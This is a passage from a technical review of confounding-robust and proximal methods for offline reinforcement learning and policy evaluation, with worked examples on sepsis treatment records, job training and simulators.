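| 15 | 432.9 | 2.69 | 48% | 30% |

Ordinary fitted-Q iteration (Γ = 1) had an error of 0.29 in the first version and chose the wrong action 28 per cent of the time in the harder one. The correction is clearly worth having, since without it the algorithm was close to guessing between the two actions at Γ = 15. "Wrong" means different from the best worst-case action, so the test shows that the algorithm solves the worst-case problem it was designed for. The test doesn't measure how well the resulting policies would do in a real environment.

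They then applied it to the MIMIC-III intensive-care records of sepsis patients, with 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and up to 11 steps. The reward is 1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Ordinary fitted-Q iteration found a policy with a clearly positive estimated value for most patients. At Γ = 2, that policy's worst-case average was slightly below zero, while the robust policy's was still above zero. By Γ = 3, even the robust policy's values were mostly negative. A modest hidden confounder could therefore account for all of the apparent benefit of the ordinary policy.

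The robust policy left more patients untreated, but it also gave more patients high doses of vasopressors. The number receiving both fluids and vasopressors rose more than tenfold as Γ increased from 1 to 2.5. A policy with a better worst case does not necessarily treat patients more gently. Bruns-Smith and Zhou say that their study is not a medical analysis.

Some of the estimates are also impossible. About 1,000 starting states had a worst-case value of −1 or less under the robust policy, and about 1,600 under the ordinary one. A patient can die only once, so no return should be below −1, and neither should the exact worst case, which is a weighted average of possible returns. Values below −1 must come from regression error, which probably makes the estimates too pessimistic for some patients. The bounds may also be loose because there are 25 actions.

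*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates such bounds for a given policy. More recent work focuses on learners that can eventually act for themselves. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also assumes fresh hidden noise at each step, and uses the confounded data to shape the rewards of an agent that then learns online. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot.

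### Processes that never end

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, bound a policy's average reward per step over an unlimited time. Their unknown is w(s), the ratio between how often the new policy and the expert visit state s in the long run. Arrivals in a state must come from somewhere, so for every state k

w(k) = average of w(s) · π(x | s) / P(x | s, u) over recorded arrivals in k from s

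The record supplies everything on the right-hand side except w and the true propensity, and the cap confines the propensity to a range. For any proposed ratio w, a linear program checks whether some permitted propensities satisfy all the equations. The bounds are the lowest and highest average rewards among the ratios that pass, and Kallus and Zhou prove that they are sharp. If no ratio passes, the record contradicts the assumptions.

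Bounds can remain informative over an unlimited horizon. In the earlier example of stable and unstable patients, with Γ = 2, always treating keeps a stable patient stable with probability at least 0.88 and restores an unstable one with probability at least 0.57. In the long run, patients are stable at least 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.12) = 83 per cent of the time. The recorded rates imply 86 per cent, and the no-assumption bounds guarantee 66 per cent. Errors do not build up here because patients keep recovering, whereas deaths in the survival example are permanent.

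Finding the extremes is much harder than checking one candidate, because the equations multiply two unknowns. Kallus and Zhou suggest a commercial solver for small problems and a gradient method for larger ones. The gradient method may stop at a local optimum, in which case the reported lower bound would be higher than the true one and no longer guaranteed to hold.

Their first test was a random walk between two states. The expert's true propensities were 1/4 and 3/4 but appeared as 1/2 in the record, which corresponds to Γ = 3. The bounds at that value contained the true average reward of 1.5 for every transition model they tried. They also tested a three-by-three grid with a hidden wind. The estimated bounds stabilized as the record grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, though larger values of Γ tended to need more data.

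They require that w(s) not depend on the hidden variable u, and write that a fixed characteristic, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, satisfies this condition. This seems wrong if the characteristic affects transitions. A harsh treatment might put frail patients in the unstable state far more often than the expert's treatment did, without affecting robust ones, so the ratio of visits would differ between the two groups. Bruns-Smith treats the condition as equivalent to a fresh draw of u at every step, which is the safer reading.

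### If the confounder persists

An analyst can test memorylessness by checking whether the earlier history helps to predict the next state, given the current recorded state and action. If patients with the same readings and treatment fare differently depending on what happened to them last week, the assumption is false. The assumption can pass this test by chance when the dataset is small, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. No such test exists for Γ, because an analyst cannot tell from the recorded data how strongly the expert responded to unrecorded factors.

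If the hidden variable persists, the robust bounds can be wrong even when the expert ignores it. Suppose half of patients are frail. Without treatment, a frail patient has a 40 per cent risk of dying at each step, and treatment lowers that risk to 20 per cent. Other patients are safe either way. Doctors toss a coin at every step to decide whether to treat, so Γ = 1. If everyone were always treated, survival over ten steps would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.55.

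An analyst who estimates the survival of treated patients at each of the ten steps and multiplies the results gets 0.65. This is too high because frail patients in the record went untreated half the time and died sooner, so the patients who reached the later steps were healthier than the survivors would be if everyone were treated. Fitted-Q evaluation, the version of fitted-Q iteration that evaluates a given policy, has the same error. At Γ = 1 the robust lower bound equals the ordinary estimate, so it is higher than the survival rate the policy achieves. Kausik and colleagues prove that such errors can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, even with unlimited data.

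The history test would detect this case, because the death rate among treated patients falls the longer they have survived. Importance weighting of complete episodes would also give the right answer, since it does not rely on the recorded state to summarise the past. But only about one ten-step sequence in a thousand consists entirely of treatment, so importance weighting needs a lot of data.

If the expert does respond to the lasting variable, the weight for a complete episode is the product of the weights for its decisions. In the first survival example, each of the ten weights could be as low as 0.75, and their product as low as 0.06. The guaranteed survival rate falls from 0.20 to 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.02. Kallus and Zhou call such bounds exponentially conservative.

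Bruns-Smith compared the two kinds of bound on tasks with confounding only at the first step. On a graph with eight states, the estimate without confounding was 0.70, the memoryless bound was 0.40, and Namkoong and colleagues' bound, which allows the hidden variable to persist, was 0.03. On a mountain-car task, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the figures in the same order were −15.7, −16.0 and −64.5.

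The gap is probably only partly due to persistence, the explanation Bruns-Smith gives. The mountain-car task lasts 20 steps, twice as long as the episodes that Namkoong and colleagues consider practical for importance weighting. In the usual version of the task, each step has a reward of −1, so a 20-step return of −64.5 is impossible. The two methods also define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith set Γ to the same value for both, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds improved on two of the four tasks and remained unusable on the others.

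Statisticians who study long-term treatment have developed models that do not require memorylessness. Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, extends the marginal sensitivity model to several periods. One version limits how confounding can distort the final outcome, while others also limit its effect on the patient's later measurements. Tan derives formulas for sharp bounds and for simpler, more conservative ones. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* does the same for policies that raise or lower the odds of treatment instead of fixing it. It shows that unlimited data would determine the sharp bounds, but practical estimators are hard to build even for two periods.

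Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, fit several models of the environment instead of computing exact bounds. Each model has its own hidden variable and is consistent with the data. They measure how much the models' estimates of a policy's value differ, and call this delphic uncertainty to distinguish it from uncertainty due to limited data or chance. Their learner avoids actions where delphic uncertainty is high, which improved the learned policies in their experiments. The method offers no guarantee, however, because the fitted models are only a sample of those that match the data and may not include the worst environment.

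## How to choose the assumed strength of confounding

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the true confounding stays within the assumed Γ, and confounded data place no upper limit on Γ. If the expert took different actions in the same state, a record of single decisions is consistent with random choice at the recorded frequencies (Γ = 1), with choices fully determined by a hidden variable (infinite Γ), and with every degree of influence in between. Choosing Γ therefore requires judging how much the expert could have relied on unrecorded information.

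Biases from nonrandom treatment generally do not shrink as the sample grows, as *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) points out, so more data can make a false conclusion look firmer. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but confounding puts one of them 2 percentage points ahead in the record. With 200 patients, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. With 200,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the gap looks conclusive.

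### The cost of a wrong value

In the earlier two-action example, 30 of 50 cases succeeded under the first action and 10 of 50 under the second. Suppose a clinic now gives everyone the second action and is considering a switch to the first. The sharp bounds from the marginal model guarantee the following change in the success rate.

| Γ | Guaranteed change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +40 |
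| 1.5 | +25 |
| 2 | +15 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −12.5 |

If the clinic assumes Γ = 2 and the true value is 4, it switches expecting to gain at least 15 points, but it could lose 12.5. If it assumes Γ = 4 and the true value is 1.5, it keeps the second action and gives up at least 25 points.

If the assumed Γ is too small, the guarantee does not hold, including Kallus and Zhou's guarantee that a learned policy will be no worse than the baseline. The policy may still perform well, because the real environment is rarely the worst one allowed. In the simulation by Jin and colleagues, the true Γ was about 4.5, but the policy chosen for worst-case improvement had its highest true value when the assumed Γ was about 2.7. So even if an analyst could tune Γ for performance, they might choose a value too small for the guarantee to hold.

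### Benchmarking against recorded variables

A doctor may find it hard to say whether some missing variable could double the odds of treatment, but easier to say whether it could matter more than blood pressure. Hsu and Small (2013), in *Calibrating Sensitivity Analyses to Observed Covariates in Observational Studies*, proposed calibrating sensitivity parameters in this way, and illustrated the idea with data on smoking and lead in the blood. Their model has one parameter for the hidden variable's link to treatment and another for its link to the outcome. A cap on the odds needs only the first, and a common procedure is:

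1. Estimate each case's propensity from all the recorded variables.
2. Leave one variable out and estimate the propensities again.
3. For each case, divide the larger of the two odds by the smaller.
4. Repeat for the other variables, and use the largest ratios as a guide to Γ.

For example, suppose half of patients have high blood pressure, and doctors treat 70 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the others. Without the blood pressure readings, every patient's propensity is 50 per cent and the odds are 1. With the readings, the odds are 2.33 or 0.43, a change by a factor of 2.33 in either direction, so the benchmark for the marginal model is 2.33. Rosenbaum's model compares two patients directly, so its benchmark is 2.33 / 0.43 = 5.4. An analyst who takes the benchmark from one model and the bounds from the other will get a meaningless answer.

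Jin and colleagues used this procedure for the Head Start data, where they had no instrument. They took the 95th percentile of the ratios across children, then the highest value across the three preschool options. Family income gave the largest benchmark, 3.6, followed by the mother's test score at 2.55. The child's gender gave the smallest, 1.49. They set Γ to 3.6, but the recommended policy was stable for Γ from 1.5 to 4, so the choice mattered little.

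The value 3.6 may be too low, because the cap has to hold for every child and the 95th percentile excludes the most extreme 5 per cent of ratios. It may also be too high, because two random forests fitted to different sets of variables will give somewhat different predictions even if the omitted variable is irrelevant, so part of each benchmark is probably noise.

### Why benchmarks can be too low

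A hidden variable need not resemble the recorded ones. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) note in *Hidden yet quantifiable* that the true strength of confounding can differ arbitrarily from the calibrated strength, even with unlimited data. This is a particular concern with expert demonstrations, because experts may act on information that isn't recorded. Namkoong and colleagues observe that clinicians use visual impressions that are seldom entered in the electronic record, and these may matter more than anything in it.

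Benchmarks can also understate the importance of recorded variables that carry similar information. If the record contains two nearly identical blood pressure readings, leaving out either one changes almost nothing, so both get a benchmark close to 1. Leaving them out together would give the right answer, but the analyst has to know which variables to group.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) shows that informal benchmarking can fail even when the analyst's judgement about the hidden variable is correct. A tutorial, *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, reproduces the paper's example, in which a recorded variable X and a hidden variable Z are independent and have equally strong effects on both the treatment and the outcome. The treatment has no effect on the outcome, but a regression that omits Z estimates an effect of 0.5.

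Suppose the analyst correctly believes that Z is like X. The regressions show that X explains a third of the variation in treatment and a tenth of the remaining variation in the outcome. A confounder that explained the same shares would reduce the estimate from 0.5 to only about 0.31, so the effect seems real. But Z explains half of the variation in treatment that X leaves unexplained, and a third of the remaining variation in the outcome, which is enough to account for the entire estimate.

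Cinelli and Hazlett give two reasons for the mismatch. First, X has already explained some of the variation, so an equally strong Z explains a larger share of what remains. Second, the treatment depends on both X and Z, so controlling for treatment makes them correlated and distorts the apparent link between X and the outcome.

The second problem does not affect benchmarks for the odds, because these do not involve the outcome, but they can still be too low. In the blood pressure example, suppose half of patients are also in pain, independently of their blood pressure. Nobody records the pain, but doctors give it the same weight as blood pressure. They treat 90 per cent of patients with both conditions, 50 per cent of those with one and 10 per cent of those with neither, which produces the recorded rates of 70 and 30 per cent. A patient with both conditions has true odds of treatment of 9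 and nominal odds of 2.33, so the true Γ is 3.9. The benchmark of 2.33 is therefore too small, even though the analyst is right that no hidden variable matters more than blood pressure. A conclusion that holds up to Γ = 3 would exceed the benchmark but have no guarantee, because the true Γ is larger.

### Putting the benchmark into the model

Cinelli and Hazlett fix this with a formal bound for linear regression. The analyst specifies two ratios, which state how strongly the hidden variable explains the treatment and the outcome relative to X, and the method calculates the largest bias they allow. With both ratios set to 1, it correctly shows that Z could explain away the whole effect. The ratios concern only the part of the hidden variable that the recorded variables do not predict, and *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) emphasizes that this part is hard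 to reason about. For instance, if income is missing but education and postcode are recorded, the analyst has to think about income differences between people with the same education and postcode.

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build the comparison into the assumption by supposing that hidden confounding is at most k times the measured confounding. They apply this to the change in the estimated effect, to the odds of treatment and to predicted outcomes. The version for the odds works on a log scale, so doubling k squares the cap. With the blood pressure benchmark of 5.4, the Rosenbaum cap is 5.4 for k = 1 and about 30 for k = 2. This approach does not remove the problem in the pain example, where the true k is 1.3 even though the two variables are equally important to the doctors.

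The main practical gain is that the confidence interval now includes the uncertainty in the benchmark. McClean and colleagues used 5,000 birth records from Pennsylvania to estimate that smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight by 272 grams, with a 95 per cent interval from 184 to 360. The parents' education was the most important recorded confounder, and leaving it out moved the estimate by 47 grams. A hidden confounder would have to move the estimate more than five times as much as education did to bring it to zero, and about three times as much to make it statistically insignificant.

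However, the interval for the 47-gram estimate ran from 0 to 118. If the true figure were 118, a hidden confounder only 2.3 times as strong as education could remove all of the estimated effect. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the interval for the effect when k was above 2, but narrowed it on one side when k was lower. McClean and colleagues conclude that the usual practice can either overstate or understate robustness.

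They also acknowledge that the method can be abused. An analyst who benchmarks against weak variables can make it look as though only a very strong confounder could overturn a fragile result. They recommend explaining the choice of benchmark but give no general rule for making it.

### Reporting design sensitivity

An analyst can avoid choosing Γ by reporting the value at which the conclusion stops being guaranteed. In the two-action example this value, called the design sensitivity, is 3, so the first action is guaranteed to be better unless hidden information could more than triple the odds of an action or cut them to less than a third. Readers can then judge whether the expert's hidden information could have had that much influence. This works best for comparing two fixed policies. A learned policy changes with Γ, so Jin and colleagues recommend examining the results across a range of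 values.

The design sensitivity depends on the method and the sensitivity model as well as the data. Kallus and Zhou's looser bounds give 2.45 for the same two actions, so a low value may mean only that the bounds are loose.

A high design sensitivity does not prove that a policy is safe, because confounding can widen the recorded gap between two policies, as it did in the sepsis simulation. The two-armed example is the extreme case. The true value of always playing arm 1 is 0.5, but its estimated value is 1 under any finite Γ. The false conclusion that arm 1 beats a guaranteed payment of 0.75 therefore has an infinite design sensitivity.

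### A lower bound from a randomised trial

A trial assigns treatment at random, so its estimate of the effect is free of hidden confounding. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use this to test whether the confounding in an observational study is at most Γ:

1. Estimate the average effect from the trial, reweighting the participants if the target population differs from them.
2. Use the observational data and the marginal model to calculate the range of effects that Γ allows in the same population.
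3. Reject Γ if the trial's estimate is further outside the range than sampling error can explain.
4. Start at Γ = 1 and increase it until the test no longer rejects.

The smallest value of Γ that the test does not reject is a lower bound on the true Γ, valid with 95 per cent probability in large samples. Ignoring sampling error, if a trial of the two actions found that switching gains 15 points, Γ would have to be at least 2, because any smaller value would imply a gain of more than 15 points. If the trial found no gain, Γ would have to be at least 3.

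In simulations with a true Γ of 5, the test did not reject values above 5, but the lower bound was fairly loose. Its tightness depends on how well the hidden variable predicts the outcome. With unlimited data, the bound approaches the true Γ if the hidden variable completely determines the outcome, and falls to 1 if the two are unrelated. A lower bound near 1 can therefore mean that the expert relied heavily on a hidden variable that has little relation to the outcome.

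De Bartolomeis and colleagues also applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative. Researchers later traced much of the discrepancy between its observational study and its trial to the time since a woman started hormone therapy. The table shows results for all women, including those with up to 20 years of previous use, and for only the women who had not used hormone therapy before. The critical value is the smallest Γ at which the range of possible effects includes zero.

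| Outcome and group | Critical value | Lower bound on Γ | Lower bound above critical value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Heart disease, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |

A test for any confounding would flag all four rows. Comparing the bound with the critical value does not flag heart disease among women with no previous use, which fits the explanation based on time since starting. Specialists also suspect that other confounders remain for stroke, which fits the second row. The agreement is encouraging, but the margins are small. The critical values are all below 1.2, so even weak confounding can undermine a conclusion.

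If the test's lower bound exceeds the assumed Γ, the assumption is wrong and a guarantee that relies on it is unsupported. If the bound does not exceed it, the true Γ could still be any value above the bound, so the test cannot confirm a guarantee or prove that the confounding in the unflagged row was harmless. The test misses biases that cancel out on average and confounding among types of patient who were not in the trial. It also assumes that the effect is the same in both studies for people with the same values of the recorded variables. If the effect differs, the difference would look like confounding.

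### Calibrating with an instrument

In the job-training study, randomly assigned eligibility serves as an instrument. About 65 per cent of eligible applicants took part, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The instrument gives bounds on the effect of training that are valid however strongly motivation influenced participation. Jin and colleagues increased Γ until the lower bound from the marginal model was no higher than the instrument's lower bound for 80 per cent of applicants. This gave Γ = 2.5 for bounds on the effect of training and Γ = 4.5 for bounds on earnings under each option.

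These figures are hard to accept as estimates of confounding. The true effect must be above both lower bounds, so a higher bound from the marginal model does not contradict the instrument. Only non-overlapping ranges would show that Γ is too small. The procedure instead finds the Γ at which the marginal model's lower bounds fall to about the instrument's, and this depends on how informative the instrument is. In the two-action example, the marginal model's lower bound for the first action is 0.3 + 0.3/Γ. An instrument with a lower bound of 0.40 would give Γ = 3, and a weaker one with a lower bound of 0.36 would give Γ = 5, although the expert's behaviour is the same. The 80 per cent threshold is also arbitrary, and a single population of applicants should not have two values of Γ.

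The calibrated values lead to policies that assign almost nobody to training. Another method, which uses the instrument's bounds directly and minimises worst-case regret, assigns about 96 per cent of the sample to training. Much of that difference must come from the decision criterion, so a better estimate of Γ would not settle which policy to use. Jin and colleagues still call the choice of Γ unresolved in the July 2026 version of their paper.

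### Choosing Γ for a sequence of decisions

When there are several decisions, the analyst must also choose whether to use the same Γ at every step. A constant Γ makes sense if the hidden variable is memoryless and the expert follows one rule throughout. It makes less sense in a hospital where doctors rely on their impressions at admission and on protocols afterwards. Robust fitted-Q iteration applies Γ separately at each step, so its value can vary between steps.

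In the earlier survival example, assuming Γ = 2 at all ten steps guarantees that at least 20 per cent survive to the end if everyone is always treated. Assuming Γ = 4 at the first step and Γ = 1 afterwards raises the guarantee to 29 per cent. An analyst who can identify the decisions vulnerable to confounding may get a better guarantee while allowing much stronger confounding at those decisions.

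A lasting hidden variable can increase the Γ needed at later steps if the nominal propensity depends on the whole recorded history, as it does for Namkoong and colleagues. Suppose each patient has a fixed hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the expert takes action 1 two thirds of the time when the bit is 1 and one third of the time when it is 0. At the first step the nominal odds of action 1 are 1 and the true odds are 2 or 0.5, so Γ = 2 in the marginal model. Among patients for whom the expert has chosen action 1 five times in a row, the bit is 1 for 97 per cent, and the nominal odds have risen to 1.9. The other 3 per cent still have true odds of 0.5, so Γ must now be about 3.8 to include them.

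The cap in the marginal model therefore has to rise from 2 towards 4, even though the expert's rule never changes and the bit can be inferred from the history for more and more patients. Rosenbaum's model compares the two hidden values directly, so its cap is 4 at every step. For a lasting confounder and an unchanging expert, a constant Γ suits Rosenbaum's model better than the marginal model.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest using recorded variables as a guide to Γ in sequences too, but long histories make such benchmarks misleadingly small. Leaving out today's blood pressure changes little if yesterday's reading is still included. A hidden variable has no earlier readings in the data, so a fair comparison would remove blood pressure from every step. Even then, the doctors' earlier choices would still give some information about it. If the bit in the last example were a recorded variable, leaving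 it out would give a benchmark of 2 at the first step. But among patients with five identical choices, the 95th percentile of the ratios would be only 1.05, because it excludes the 3 per cent of patients who determine the cap.

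## Using proxies of the confounder to recover a policy's value

A sensitivity model gives a range whose width depends on Γ, which cannot be determined from the record. But some records include proxies, which are variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. For example, a hospital may not have noted how ill each patient was, but it may have kept a nurse's rating on arrival and a blood test whose result came back after the doctor had chosen a treatment. Proximal causal inference combines two such proxies to calculate a policy's exact value, even if nobody knows how accurate either one is. It requires assumptions about which variables affect which, instead of a cap on the odds.

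### Two kinds of proxy

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, use one proxy on the side of the action and one on the side of the outcome. With u for the hidden confounder, x for the action and y for the outcome, the conditions are:

- The action-side proxy Z may influence the action but has no direct effect on the outcome. Given u and x, Z is independent of y.
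- The outcome-side proxy W may influence the outcome, but neither the action nor Z influences W. Given u, W is independent of x and Z together.

The nurse's rating can serve as Z because the doctor may read it, but it does not directly affect whether the patient recovers. The blood test can serve as W if the nurse took the sample before treatment and the doctor chose the treatment without seeing the result. If the nurse had seen the result before rating the patient, the two proxies would be related for a reason other than illness, and the second condition would fail. Epidemiologists call both kinds of variable negative controls.

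### Solving for the effect of an action

Suppose half of patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, but their records don't include severity. Doctors treat 75 per cent of mild cases and 25 per cent of severe ones. With treatment, 70 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe ones recover. Half of all patients are therefore treated, and 60 per cent of those recover. If everyone were treated, only 50 per cent would recover.

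The nurse rates 60 per cent of mild cases and 20 per cent of severe cases as mild. The blood test is good for 80 per cent of mild cases and 20 per cent of severe ones. The analyst knows none of these rates. What the record shows is that half of all patients had a good test, and that treated patients fall into two equally large groups:

| Nurse's rating | Share with a good test | Share who recovered |
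|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Severe | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Among treated patients with a given rating, the share with good tests and the share who recover depend only on the mix of mild and severe cases. Both shares rise in fixed proportion as the share of mild cases rises, so plotting one against the other for different groups gives a straight line. Here the recovery rate rises by 0.12 when the share of good tests rises by 0.18. The share of good tests in the whole population is 0.50, which is 0.06 below the second group's share, so the recovery rate if everyone got the treatment is 0.54 − 0.06 × 0.12/0.18 = 0.50.

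The general version uses matrices of probabilities. P(W | Z, x) has a row for each value of W and a column for each value of Z, and the other matrices follow the same pattern. The independence conditions imply

P(W | Z, x) = P(W | U) P(U | Z, x)

P(y | Z, x) = P(y | U, x) P(U | Z, x)

The unknown P(U | Z, x) appears in both equations. If the 2×2 matrix P(W | Z, x) has an inverse, eliminating the unknown gives P(y | U, x) P(W | U)⁻¹ = P(y | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by P(W) = P(W | U) P(U) then gives

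P(y | do(x)) = P(y | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ P(W)

The right-hand side of the formula uses only recorded variables. An earlier method by Kuroki and Pearl had to work out P(W | U), the accuracy of the proxy, before correcting for the confounder. This formula doesn't require P(W | U) because it cancels.

The formula is a weighted average of the recovery rates in the two groups, with weights of −1/3 and 4/3 in the example. One weight is negative because both groups of treated patients are healthier than the population, so the policy's value lies outside the range of their recovery rates. Ordinary adjustment for the nurse's rating would weight the groups by the share of patients with each rating, 0.4 and 0.6, and give 0.588, hardly better than the raw 0.60.

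The same formula works for a confounder with k categories if each proxy has at least k categories and the matrix has rank k. If all the variables are jointly normal, two linear regressions are enough. Regressing the outcome on Z and x gives coefficients α₁ and α₂, and regressing W on Z and x gives β₁ and β₂. The effect of the action is then α₂ − α₁β₂/β₁.

### Weak proxies

The formula divides by the determinant of the 2×2 matrix, which is the difference between the two shares of good tests, 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18. With a poor blood test that gives a good result in 52 per cent of mild cases and 48 per cent of severe ones, the shares become 0.516 and 0.504, a difference of 0.012. With unlimited data the answer is still exactly 0.50, but the table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point error in the analyst's estimate of the second share, an ordinary sampling error for a group of 2,500 patients.

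| Estimate of the second share | Result with the accurate test | Result with the poor test |
|---|---|---|
| One point too low | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One point too high | 0.49 | −0.30 |

A recovery rate of −0.30 is impossible, which at least warns the analyst. The 0.57 looks perfectly reasonable.

### Bridge functions and completeness

A bridge function is a function of proxies whose average, given the hidden confounder, equals a quantity that would otherwise require observing the confounder. The outcome bridge h(W, x) averages to the expected outcome:

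average of h(W, x) given u = average of y given u and x

In the example, h is 0.83 for a good test and 0.17 for a bad one. It averages 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.70 among mild cases and 0.30 among severe cases, as required. Averaging h over all patients gives 0.50. To find h without seeing u, the analyst replaces u with Z and looks for a function whose average given Z and x matches the average outcome given Z and x.

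The action bridge q(Z, x) averages to 1 / P(x | u), the true importance weight. For the treatment, q is −1.33 for patients rated mild and 5.33 for patients rated severe. Weighting the treated patients' recoveries by q again gives 0.50. The true weights are 1.33 and 4, so even a fairly informative proxy can require more extreme weights than the confounder would. With the poor blood test, the outcome bridge takes the values 5.5 and −4.5, although the probability it replaces must lie between 0 and 1.

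When the confounder is continuous, finding a bridge means solving an integral equation, and the rank condition becomes completeness. *Density Ratio-Free Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning* (2025) states this condition as a requirement that if a function of u has an average of zero for every value of Z, given the action, it must be the zero function. Otherwise the confounder could vary in some way that can't be detected from Z. The equation may have several solutions, but Miao and colleagues prove that under completeness they all give the same causal effect.

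### Past and current observations as proxies

In a sequence of decisions, the recorded observations can be used as the proxies. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state follows a Markov decision process but the record contains only a noisy observation of it. The expert sees the true state, so that state is a hidden confounder. The previous and current observations are independent given the true state, so the previous one can serve as Z and the current one as W.

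Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor (2020) used this idea in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*. For every step and action, they invert the matrix that gives the probability of each current observation after each previous one. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2021) show why the resulting formula is hard to use with real data. The formula treats the steps of an episode as independent draws, so estimating it means averaging over every combination of steps from different episodes, or a billion combinations for 1,000 episodes of three steps. The method generally did very badly in Bennett and Kallus's tests.

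Bennett and Kallus instead apply proximal causal inference once per step. The choice of proxies limits the policies that they can evaluate, because a policy cannot use the variable that serves as Z:

| The new policy may use | Z | W |
|---|---|---|
| The current observation | The previous observation | The current observation |
| The last k observations | The observation from k steps ago | The current observation |
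| Everything except one sensor | That sensor's current reading | The other current readings |

With a longer memory, Z must come from further in the past, so it is less closely related to the current state and the bridges are harder to estimate. The third choice avoids this problem. It suits a robot that had an expensive sensor during data collection but will not have it when deployed, as long as the two sets of readings have independent errors.

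### Estimating the value of a policy

The estimator of Bennett and Kallus resembles the doubly robust methods for a single decision. It fits the action bridges from the first step to the last, then the outcome bridges from the last step to the first. With Y for the estimated reward from a given step onwards, each backward step computes

Yₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + γ [ Σₓ hₜ(Wₜ, x) + qₜ(Zₜ, xₜ) (mₜ Yₜ − hₜ(Wₜ, xₜ)) ]

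Here r is the recorded reward, and mₜ is 1 if the new policy would have taken the recorded action xₜ and 0 otherwise. The sum over h predicts the future reward, and the term with q corrects the prediction using what happened next. As with other doubly robust estimators, small errors in the bridges largely cancel. The algorithm fits each bridge against an adversary, which searches for a function of the proxies that reveals a violation of the bridge's equation. The fits depend on one another, so an error in one can spread to others. The variance grows at least roughly with the square of the number of steps, and faster if the proxies get weaker over those steps.

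*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) covers processes that never end and follow the same rules at every step. Its weight bridge represents how much more often the new policy visits a state than the expert did, combined with the usual correction for the action. This avoids multiplying together separate weights for every step. The paper gives one estimator based on the value bridge, one based on the weight bridge and a doubly robust one that uses both.

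Their toy example has two states, two actions and two observations, and the policy being evaluated acts at random. When the behaviour policy matched its action to the hidden state 75 per cent of the time, the random policy's true value was 4.94. The proximal estimate was 5.01, and an ordinary estimate that treated the observation as the state gave 7.0. When the behaviour policy matched 25 per cent of the time, the true value was 5.03, the proximal estimate 5.07 and the ordinary estimate 3.0. Each estimate used 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, which is a lot of data for a problem with two states.

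### The sepsis simulator

Bennett and Kallus tested their estimator on a simulator of sepsis treatment with eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. Each episode lasts three steps. A random quarter of patients are recorded as not diabetic, whatever their true status. The simulated doctors know the true status and follow the best possible policy 90 per cent of the time, acting at random otherwise. Bennett and Kallus evaluated a policy learned by ordinary dynamic programming on the confounded record. Its true value is −2.275, worse than the doctors' −1.799.

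The table shows the results over 50 repetitions with 10,000 episodes each. The last column is how often each method correctly found that the new policy was worse than the doctors.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.370 | 0.597 | 0.599 | 82% |
| Proximal, automatic setting | −2.459 | 0.182 | 0.258 | 100% |
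| Ordinary model, confounding ignored | −1.261 | 0.054 | 1.015 | 0% |

The ordinary method was precise and wrong every time. A hospital that trusted it would have replaced its doctors with a worse policy.

The first row uses the setting that came closest to the truth, which nobody would know in practice. The automatic version instead runs all 81 settings, discards estimates outside the range of the observed rewards, and takes the median of the rest. It worked better than the best single setting, which suggests that individual runs are fragile. Bennett and Kallus also report high variance with about 1,000 episodes in a toy problem with only three states.

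The simulator also does not meet the simplest condition for bridges to exist, that there be at least as many possible observations as states. It has 2,880 states but only 1,440 observations, because a patient with unrecorded diabetes can look the same as one without it. An exact outcome bridge would have to predict the same future for both patients, so it probably does not exist here. The small remaining bias is encouraging, but it was observed in only one simulator, with short episodes and limited confounding.

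### Learning a policy with proxies

To choose a policy, a learner has to compare many candidates, and the one with the highest estimate may owe its rank to sampling error. Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, address this with an algorithm called P3O:

1. For each candidate policy, find all the sequences of outcome bridges that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one.
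2. Calculate the policy's value under each of these sequences and keep the lowest.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Lu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of the best one in its class by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes, so four times as much data halves the bound. The data need to cover only the best policy, not every candidate. They measure coverage by the average squared action bridge, which is large when the proxies are weak. If a policy uses the full history, only an observation from before the first step can serve as Z.

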